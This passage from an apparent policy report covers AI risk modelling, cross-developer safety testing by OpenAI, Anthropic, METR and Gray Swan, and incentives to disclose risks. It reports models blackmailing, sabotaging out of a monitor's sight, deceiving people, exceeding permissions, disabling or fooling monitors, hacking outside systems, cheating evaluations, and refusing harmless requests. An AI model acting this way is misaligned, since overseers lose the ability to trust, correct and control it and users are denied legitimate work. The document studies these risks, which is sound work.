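The trial also assumed that attackers could use an AI model without restrictions and that defenders would not respond. To account for safeguards, the researchers suggest multiplying the estimated harm by the chance that an attacker gets past them. In the invented example, AI adds $56.8m of harm a year. If attackers have a one-in-four chance of getting past a company's safeguards, the added harm falls to $14.2m. This is an advantage over a capability threshold, which can show that a company needs safeguards but not how much they reduce harm.

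The researchers' figures for the best AI, 55% of tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, are already out of date. OpenAI's Astra has since scored 100% on another hacking benchmark, ExploitBench. The hypothetical AI in the trial is probably closer to the best AI of 2026 than the one the trial treated as current. Once models can solve every task in a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and the experts have to start again with a harder one.

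### Why storms are easier

Modellers can check their models against records of past storms and floods, although the worst storms are rare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, observes that AI has no such record, because the catastrophes in question have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Even data on ordinary cyberattacks are unreliable, because attackers mostly reveal their successes, some victims hide their losses, and incident databases often don't record whether AI played a part. As more attackers adopt AI, it will also become harder to find out what they could have done without it.

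Attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours, whereas a storm's path doesn't depend on how well houses are protected. Murray and colleagues give the example of a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. A risk model built around one typical attack may therefore be wrong within a year, even if it was right at the start.

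An insured building also changes little between an insurer's survey and a storm. But an AI model can gain new tools after its developer has tested it, and a stronger model may replace it within months. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than four times that share the following year.

Finally, storm modellers know what kind of event they are looking for, even though their 10,000 simulated years contain storms that nobody has seen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about medicines. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With frontier AI, there may be possible harms that nobody has thought of yet, and nobody can assign a probability to those.

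Cyberattacks are probably the easiest AI risk to model because they happen often. Modellers of loss of control have no comparable past cases to work from.

### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

Multiplying the averages, as in the worked example, gives the correct expected harm only if the inputs vary independently. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove very useful or barely useful to attackers. In the first case, 120 groups attack and 12% of their attempts succeed. In the second, 40 groups attack and 4% of their attempts succeed. The averages are still 80 groups and 8%, but the expected harm is $96m, not $76.8m, because the high values occur together. Murray and colleagues make each input depend on the benchmark score, which captures some of this effect, but they do not measure how the number of attackers rises with the chance of success.

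A Bayesian network can represent such links in a diagram of causes and effects, where each element has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. SaferAI's researchers already use a simple one to model the stages of an attack. Jackson and co-authors have proposed a broader network that covers defences as well as attacks and calculates whether a risk has crossed a threshold, which could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

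In another invented example, a regulator sets the limit at a 5% yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs more than $1bn. Experts put the chance at 10% if a new model has a certain ability and 2% if it does not. Before testing, they think there is a 30% chance that it has the ability, so the overall risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%, which is below the limit.

The developer then runs a test that detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 20% of the time when it is absent. The result is positive. The chance that the model has the ability rises to:

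(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

The yearly risk is now about 7.3%, above the limit. If better defences reduced the two starting figures from 10% and 2% to 4% and 1%, the risk would fall to about 3% and the developer could go ahead. The developer can therefore use the same network to interpret the test result and to check whether a proposed remedy is enough.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the tables can grow exponentially with the number of causes. An element with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, most of which experts would have to guess. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other in turn. And it can only calculate whether the risk is above the 5% limit, so someone still has to decide what the limit should be.

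### Dark Speculation

Carpenter and colleagues try to solve the problem of missing events. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Their process, which they call dark speculation, is meant to help people think of catastrophes in the last group before they happen.

One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what and when someone could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. The organisers add these figures to their estimate of the total risk, publish the account and the estimates, and repeat the process with a new account.

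The idea comes from terrorism insurance. Under a US government programme, insurers have had to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the place, time and wind. No such attack had taken place, but insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered in the area. The programme mainly required estimates of losses, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want to know how likely the event is.

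They calculate what an analyst misses by relying only on past events:

missed yearly loss = (1 − chance of thinking of the event anyway) × yearly rate × average loss

An event that happens once in 200 years and costs $10bn has an expected loss of $50m a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would, on average, miss $40m of that. These figures are again invented.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is the best part of the design. People who have spent weeks making a disaster believable may come to find it likely, while an underwriter can read the same story and put the chance near zero. The process can therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. But if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, it could make an exaggerated fear seem more credible by attaching a calculated probability to it.

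Carpenter and colleagues also build an advantage for speculation into their mathematics by assuming that an analyst who does not speculate can never estimate an imagined event better than one who does. They allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates, but in that part of the model the mistakes average out to zero. In practice, underwriters with similar training could all make the same mistake, and they would have no real disaster to check their estimates against. They may also know much less about AI than about buildings in Atlanta.

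### Who builds the models, and who checks them?

The workshop left most questions about AI risk models open. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with the Bayesian-network proposal. Some of them helped design one or the other, but they are candid about the weaknesses of both.

Participants did not settle who should build the risk models. Some thought developers should produce at least the first version, since they know most about their own AI, and that outside evaluators should check, challenge or extend it with independent information. An organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit it. Outside evaluators would need to understand both AI and the relevant field, such as biology or network security, and few people do.

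It is even less clear how to check a risk model. Evaluators have no real catastrophes to compare it with, but they can vary the inputs to see whether the conclusions hold, and they can test one part at a time. In the worked example, a controlled trial could measure whether AI raises the chance of success at one stage from 25% to 40%, but not how many groups would decide to attack. A risk model could pass all these tests and still omit the attack that eventually happens.

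Participants disagreed about how often to update a risk model, but generally thought that updates should follow important developments, such as a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack. A fixed schedule, like the twice-yearly recalibration of the banks' margin formula, might be too slow in some months and wasteful in others. Participants also doubted that the people who build and test risk models had the resources to keep up.

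Simulated experts would make updates cheaper, so some participants wanted to explore them. But the AI making the estimates may be the same kind of AI as the one being assessed. As models get better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, their estimates could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Policymakers may also distrust an AI's safety estimate, even if it is accurate.

There was more agreement that the field should have several risk models instead of a single official one. If all developers relied on the same model, they would share its errors, as the banks did with their margin formula. Developers could still share some components, such as descriptions of the stages of an attack. Cybersecurity already has a public catalogue of these, MITRE ATT&CK, which the SaferAI trial used. No equivalent exists for biological weapons or loss of control.

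Some participants suggested a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares many independent models and reports on them together. They also noted that governments have pressured the panel to be cautious in its estimates. AI developers would have a strong commercial reason to pressure an AI body in the same way.

### Are uncertain numbers better than none?

The best argument for using numbers is that they make disagreements visible. Two experts may both say that a model "significantly" helps attackers, although one thinks 8% of attacks will succeed and the other thinks 20%. In the worked example, those estimates give an expected harm of $76.8m and $192m. Once the experts write their numbers down, they can see that they disagree about the chance of success and look for a test that would settle it. Numerical predictions can also be checked against what happens. If a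 risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays level, its builders have to explain the error.

However, a figure such as $76.8m looks far more certain than it is. The harm ranges from $12m, less than without AI, if all four inputs are at the low end of their invented ranges, to $640m if all four are at the high end. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose a favourable figure from each range and defend every one. Adding detail may not help. Several workshop participants thought complicated models could create a false sense of accuracy when the data are this poor.

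One answer is to use coarser numbers. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that places likelihood and severity in broad bands. A band would be harder to mistake for a precise measurement, though a developer could still argue that an estimate belongs in the next band.

Risk estimates are also more reliable for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether an AI is safe enough to release. Two risk models may produce different estimates of total harm but both show that one safeguard prevents more of it than another, and a company can act on that. The release decision is much harder because any set of scenarios covers only some of the ways an AI could cause harm. The estimated total is therefore likely to be too low, unless the individual estimates are inflated. A total above the limit still gives the developer a good reason to stop, but a total below it does not show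 that the AI is safe.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of risk with firm guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable. Aviation limits the most serious failures to less than one per billion flight hours, but engineers also know how an aircraft's parts are supposed to work. AI developers train their models instead of designing each part, and cannot yet offer guarantees of that kind. For now, a risk model can help them decide what to test and which safeguards to strengthen, but a low estimate should not be enough to justify releasing an AI that has crossed a capability threshold.

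## Has any common assessment been run on models from several developers?

A shared risk model would need test results that are comparable across companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, METR assessed four developers in 2026, and the security start-up Gray Swan now runs one set of tests on models from many companies. These are common assessments, but none gives outsiders a fair comparison of catastrophic risk.

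### What makes results comparable

Two developers' results are comparable if testers give both models the same tasks, work equally hard to draw out their abilities, provide the same tools and safeguards, and score the results the same way.

The number of attempts a team allows can change the result, even with the same model and task. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of its attempts. A team that allows one attempt will probably record a failure, while a team that allows 20 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of recording at least one success.

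The settings used to run a test can change which model ranks higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over a logic benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. It scored 38.3% with two of OpenAI's own settings, which keep the reasoning and summarise older material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%.

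François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation that runs the benchmark, accepted settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them and their cost. This seems the right rule for catastrophic risk too, because an attacker would use whatever works best. Giving models "the same tools" should then mean giving each one equally good tools, even if the software differs.

Testers also have to contain the models they equip. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (August 2026) reported that models from both companies had tried to get into outside systems during tests and had sometimes succeeded.

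Testing a model with its company's safety filters on measures the danger of the product, while testing it with the filters off measures what the model could do for someone who got past them. Both results are useful, but one company's filtered results are not comparable with another's unfiltered results.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's API, the interface programmers use to access a model, and each relaxed some of its own outer filters so that the tests could run.

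The companies mainly examined how the models tend to behave, such as whether they deceive people or help with crimes. They did not try to establish whether a model had reached a capability threshold. They tested only models already on sale, which reveals little about future products and so carries less antitrust risk.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's largest test, in which one AI model questioned another. A version of Claude Opus 4 that rarely refuses played the user, starting from 250 prompts. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model had taken part. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

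OpenAI (2025) mostly used existing sets of prompts. It also ran 13 simulated tasks that tempt a model to break a rule and lie about it. OpenAI designed these tasks with Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and ran each one 100 times.

| Tester | Test | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious | Special instructions encouraged the models to comply |
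| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 did so in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in less than 1% | The scenarios were extreme |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a fictional company | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to change the scenario for these two |
| Anthropic | Sabotage hidden from a monitor | Claude models succeeded more often | The set-up did not keep models' hidden reasoning between turns |
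| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | The test no longer separates these models |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks | Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini | Grading errors explain most of the gap |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 answered more and made more errors | Models normally have web access |
| OpenAI | Scheming in the 13 tasks | Almost no difference between the companies | Most tasks targeted OpenAI's own smaller models |

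Neither company wanted readers to rank the models. OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and Bowman and colleagues preferred broad impressions to precise comparisons because they knew their own models much better.

Their caution was justified. Anthropic's main set-up handled tools through plain text, in a format built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with this format in about 6% of conversations, often by claiming to use a tool without doing so. Anthropic also ran that test with Claude's extended reasoning switched off, whereas OpenAI usually left it on, so the two companies tested the same two Claude models under different conditions.

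The graders also made mistakes. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a landlord who wants to keep out families and disabled people asks how to hide this from tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants and explained the duty to treat everyone equally, but the automatic grader marked its answer as a failure. OpenAI found such errors for every model, but more often for the two Claude models, which tended to redirect requests that other models bluntly refused.

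Even Anthropic's own methods gave different results. In the main test, o3 generally did as well as the Claude models or better. When a different AI auditor investigated each model 50 times without a list of scenarios, o3 did no better than the Claude models. A company that published only one of these tests could have given quite different impressions of its rival, depending on which one it chose.

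The exercise was still worthwhile because each company saw its models in situations its own staff had not designed. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests supported OpenAI's earlier findings about reasoning models, and concluded that more standardised testing software would make another round easier. Bowman and colleagues thought that direct coordination took a lot of work, and that publishing the test materials would reach more developers. Both conclusions are reasons to use a shared framework, although neither company proposed one.

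### The second round

Researchers at both companies hoped to repeat the exercise. But Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a new agreement. Under the terms described in Rai (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, each company would have given the other API access to its commercial models and promised not to keep data from the tests. That promise might have prevented another dispute like the one in 2025.

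The second round does not appear to have taken place. Rai described the talks as continuing, but two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage. By early December, there was still no news of a signed agreement. Ehsan sees this as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape, which goes too far because the first round was voluntary and did happen. Still, a test that either competitor can cancel is a poor basis for regular comparison.

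### METR's assessment of four developers

An outside assessor can avoid some of these problems. METR (2025) planned to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. It published the first of these assessments, the Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the work. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used AI agents in their own work. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It examined three questions:

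- **Could they do it?** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. Agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- **Would they try?** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they took extreme steps to gain lasting power.
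- **Would anyone stop them?** The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and agents could sometimes disable or fool it.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so the finding does not show that December's stronger models had the same limits.

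In the most detailed test, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. The method is promising, but a result from one company is weak evidence of how well the monitors at the other three work.

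METR's summary gives conclusions for the industry as a whole, without scoring individual companies. This may have made it easier for rivals to take part, but customers and regulators cannot use the summary to tell which company is safest. Outsiders also cannot repeat the whole assessment, because much of the evidence is confidential. The companies had no right to approve the final report, according to secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

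Later, in October, Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team, though it may still withhold user data and information about legal matters and model architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic cannot block publication but can ask METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance.

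METR has also studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and estimated that AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. The public version of the study omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers need that analysis to judge whether progress will keep accelerating.

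### Checking Anthropic's own assessment

METR also reviews reports in which Anthropic assesses its own models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk from automated AI research. Both times, METR reviewed the original text and then Anthropic's planned changes, so outside review can affect what a company publishes.

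In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI behaviour that people did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. METR examined that claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

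METR's best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right answer. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An assessor who checked only the final rating would have missed this. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the rating could be wrong for the next model even if Anthropic changes nothing else.

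METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the published report would probably have been too optimistic. The review is a good argument for giving outsiders confidential access, but it covers only one company's reasoning, so it cannot show whether a rival's is better.

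### Gray Swan's test for cheating

In early December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures how often AI agents cheat by exploiting a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. No developer wrote this test. The table gives results across 25 scenarios. Most come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, and the figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

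| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The models differ greatly, and these figures make that clearer than METR's summary or the 2025 exercise did. The gap between the two Google models is also much larger than the gaps between the three leading companies' best models, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

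Small differences between models' scores mean less, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. OpenAI had the same problem in its scheming tests and also counted how many tasks each model schemed in rarely or never. A similar count would make Gray Swan's percentages easier to interpret.

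A model that cheats on a capability assessment can get a score it did not earn, though the cheating is not itself a catastrophe. METR found agents cheating in some apparently successful runs of long tasks. Gray Swan's tracker also covers resistance to hidden malicious instructions and safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which are the part of the tracker most relevant to catastrophic risk.

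Gray Swan funds its own public assessments and controls their conclusions. It has also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, so Nvidia will know in advance how those tests work. Nvidia's open-weight models were among the worst at avoiding cheating.

### Which conditions each exercise met

| Exercise | Same tasks? | Same effort? | Same tools and safeguards? | Same scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
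| Anthropic's tests, 2025 | Mostly | No, its staff knew Claude better | No, it built the main set-up for Claude | Yes, but by a Claude model |
| OpenAI's tests, 2025 | Yes, though many targeted its own models | No, its staff knew GPT models better | Mostly | Same grader, with more errors on Claude |
| METR's assessment of four developers | In part | Unclear | No, each company had its own monitoring | One assessor, relying heavily on judgement |
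| Gray Swan's cheating test | Yes | Unclear from the percentages | Unclear from the percentages | Yes |

Gray Swan comes closest to a common test, and METR had by far the deepest access. METR may soon be able to run a common test with deep access. It has an agreement with Anthropic, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, partly to meet a promise OpenAI made under a White House accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR tested both companies' internal models under the same conditions, it could produce the comparison that the companies could not make themselves.

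## Why would a developer disclose its risks to rivals, and what should stay unpublished?

Any common test of unreleased models depends on developers sharing information they could keep to themselves. Rivals can use that information to make their own models safer, while the company that discloses it spends staff time, gets bad press, and may face lawsuits. Each company would therefore prefer that the others disclose, which economists call a free-rider problem.

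### The free-rider problem

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each found a dangerous weakness that affects both companies' models. Each disclosure benefits each company by 2, because an accident at either one would hurt the whole industry, but the company that discloses also loses 3.

| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A stays silent | A gets 2, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

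If both disclose, each gains 2 from its own disclosure and 2 from the other's, and loses 3 by disclosing, for a net gain of 1. But A always does better by staying silent. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B discloses, and 0 instead of −1 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both stay silent and get nothing.

A reward of more than 1 for disclosing reverses this. With a reward of 1.5, if B discloses, A gets 2.5 by disclosing and 2 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A gets 0.5 by disclosing and 0 by staying silent. A fine for silence would have the same effect. The reward can be much smaller than the cost of 3 because the discloser already gets 2 back from its own disclosure.

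Developers could also change the incentives themselves. Banks must contribute to ORX's pool of loss records to see it. Under a similar rule, a developer that disclosed nothing would get 0 instead of 2 from its rival's disclosure, so A would do better to disclose if it expected B to do the same. Repeated exchanges also encourage disclosure. If A hides a weakness this year, it gains 1, but if B then stops sharing, A loses 1 every year afterwards. A should keep disclosing if the exchange has at least an even chance of continuing each year.

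Both remedies fail if nobody notices that a member is holding back. A large bank loss usually shows up in the accounts eventually, but a developer can find a weakness and not report it without any outsider knowing.

### Why silence can look like bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a company might disclose unflattering facts without any reward. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer can prove its score at no cost, and customers value a product according to how safe they expect it to be. If every developer is silent, customers expect the average, 50, so every developer above 50 has a reason to prove its score. Customers then expect the silent ones to average 25, so those above 25 disclose as well. This continues until everyone has disclosed except a developer at 0, which has nothing to gain.

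The argument fails when disclosure is costly, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the following two years. Suppose it costs the equivalent of 10 points of safety. If every developer below some score *t* is silent, customers expect the silent ones to average *t*/2. A developer exactly at *t* gets the same from disclosing as from staying silent:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20

Developers below 20 therefore stay silent. A developer at 15, for example, is left with 5 if it discloses, but customers treat it as a 10 if it says nothing.

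| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | What customers expect of a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody above 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 | Everyone | 50 |

The developers that stay silent are always the least safe ones, whose results the public most needs. This is a good argument for a shared framework, since a standard test and report should make disclosure cheaper. In this example, cutting the cost from 30 to 10 reduces the share of silent developers from 60% to 20%.

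Frontier AI does not fit the other assumptions well. Outsiders can seldom verify a developer's claims and may not know whether it ran a particular test. A developer may also have a good reason to stay silent, such as not wanting to help someone build a weapon. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, who may care more about price and quality than about a small risk to everyone else.

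Some developers publish bad news. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August, it explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. But a reader cannot tell from this disclosure whether Anthropic's models are riskier than those of a rival that published nothing.

### The economics of sharing security information

Cybersecurity companies have long exchanged information about attacks. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, 2005) models this with two competing firms that each choose their prices, how much to spend on security and how much to tell each other about security problems.

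Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing and spending reinforce each other, so when one firm does more, the other has a reason to do more. Firms also gain more from sharing when they are large and when customers see their products as close substitutes. These findings are encouraging for frontier AI, where a few big companies sell similar products.

The result is theoretical, though, and concerns information that helps both firms defend themselves. A test showing that one developer's model is more dangerous than another's could instead move customers from the first to the second. Rivals would probably share reports of attacks long before they shared such test results.

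### What the law requires

Governments can give developers a reason to disclose their risks by penalising those that don't. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York, through its RAISE Act, and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

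| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |
| What the public gets | The company safety framework and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce the risk |
| What the government gets | Incident reports and summaries of the risk from models used inside the company | Incident reports | The full framework, a report on each model and incident reports |
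| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three require some disclosure, but none requires a developer to tell its rivals more than it tells the public, and the most useful details go to governments.

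The American fines are also small. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. A developer that expected a disclosure to delay an important product might well prefer to pay the fine. The European fine is large enough to change that decision. The American laws probably work more through publicity, because journalists and employees can point out when a company breaks a commitment it has published.

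### Fear of lawsuits

A company's disclosure can also become evidence against it. If a developer reports that its model sometimes helps people evade laboratory screening, and someone later uses the model to do that, the report shows that the company knew about the risk.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that companies hide what they learn from investigating their own accidents, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They point to signs of this in cyber insurance, where a company or its insurer sometimes prefers to call a lawyer before a safety engineer, and they see no reason why AI would be different. When the findings stay hidden, other companies do not learn from the accident.

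They suggest that governments change the rules on which documents a court can demand, and set up a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. They oppose blanket immunity for certified companies.

That limit matters because people harmed by an AI system need evidence too. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs and test results available. Companies could then report an accident without making their legal position much worse, but they could not hide the facts by putting them in a report.

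### Reputation and insurance

A developer's reputation depends partly on its rivals' conduct. Trout and colleagues compare frontier AI to nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and argue that a similar AI accident would hurt all frontier developers. A company can therefore benefit from disclosing its own risks to rivals. But in the short run, a company that reports ten incidents looks worse than one that reports none, even if the second never checked for any.

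Insurers could give developers a financial reason to disclose risks. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurance policies currently cover most of the risk from AI agents without mentioning it or pricing it in. Insurers have begun to write exclusions. The report recommends that insurers offering cover require performance tests, attacks by expert testers and detailed logs. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, although several of the recommendations follow established practice in cyber insurance.

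Most of these policies would cover businesses that use AI, so the demands would reach frontier developers only indirectly. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and a fault in one model could cause claims at thousands of businesses at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the developer, at least for now. Businesses would then bear those losses themselves, which would give them a reason to ask developers for better evidence.

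### A mutual insurer owned by AI developers

Ordinary insurers cannot supply enough capital to cover an AI catastrophe. Trout and colleagues propose that frontier developers insure each other through a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. They cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear operators own, and consider it critical to the nuclear industry's effective self-regulation.

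A mutual insurer would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety. If six members shared a $10 billion loss equally, each would pay about $1.7 billion, including the five that did not cause the accident. Before agreeing to this, members would want to know what the others were doing, and they could refuse to cover a developer that would not tell them. Trout and colleagues also expect a mutual to pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund alone.

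Insurance prices could also encourage disclosure. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss and a careless one has a 3% chance. Their expected losses are $100 million and $300 million a year. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge each the average, $200 million. The careful developer can save $100 million by proving that it is careful, and the insurer can then charge the developer that stays silent $300 million. This is Grossman and Milgrom's argument again, with an inspector who can check the claims.

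There are two serious difficulties. Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well enough to set such prices, so the members would probably argue over the prices, and each would have a commercial interest in the outcome. There are also too few frontier developers to spread a very large loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone.

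One proposal is a layered scheme like the one the Price-Anderson Act created for American nuclear power. Commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the operators together cover about $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. A $10 trillion pandemic would cost more than 700 times the operators' layer, so in the worst cases a mutual insurer for AI developers would pay for very little of the damage. It would be useful mainly for making members inspect each other before an accident. In return for its support, a government could require stronger security and more disclosure. It could also give the insurer summary scores from classified tests of biological or cyber abilities, which no private assessor could produce.

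### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Six frontier developers already exchange some information about risks. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. It had also tried informally briefing researchers at other companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports on misuse.

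The agreement covers three subjects:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as who is trying to break into a developer's systems and how
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cyber prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the Forum.

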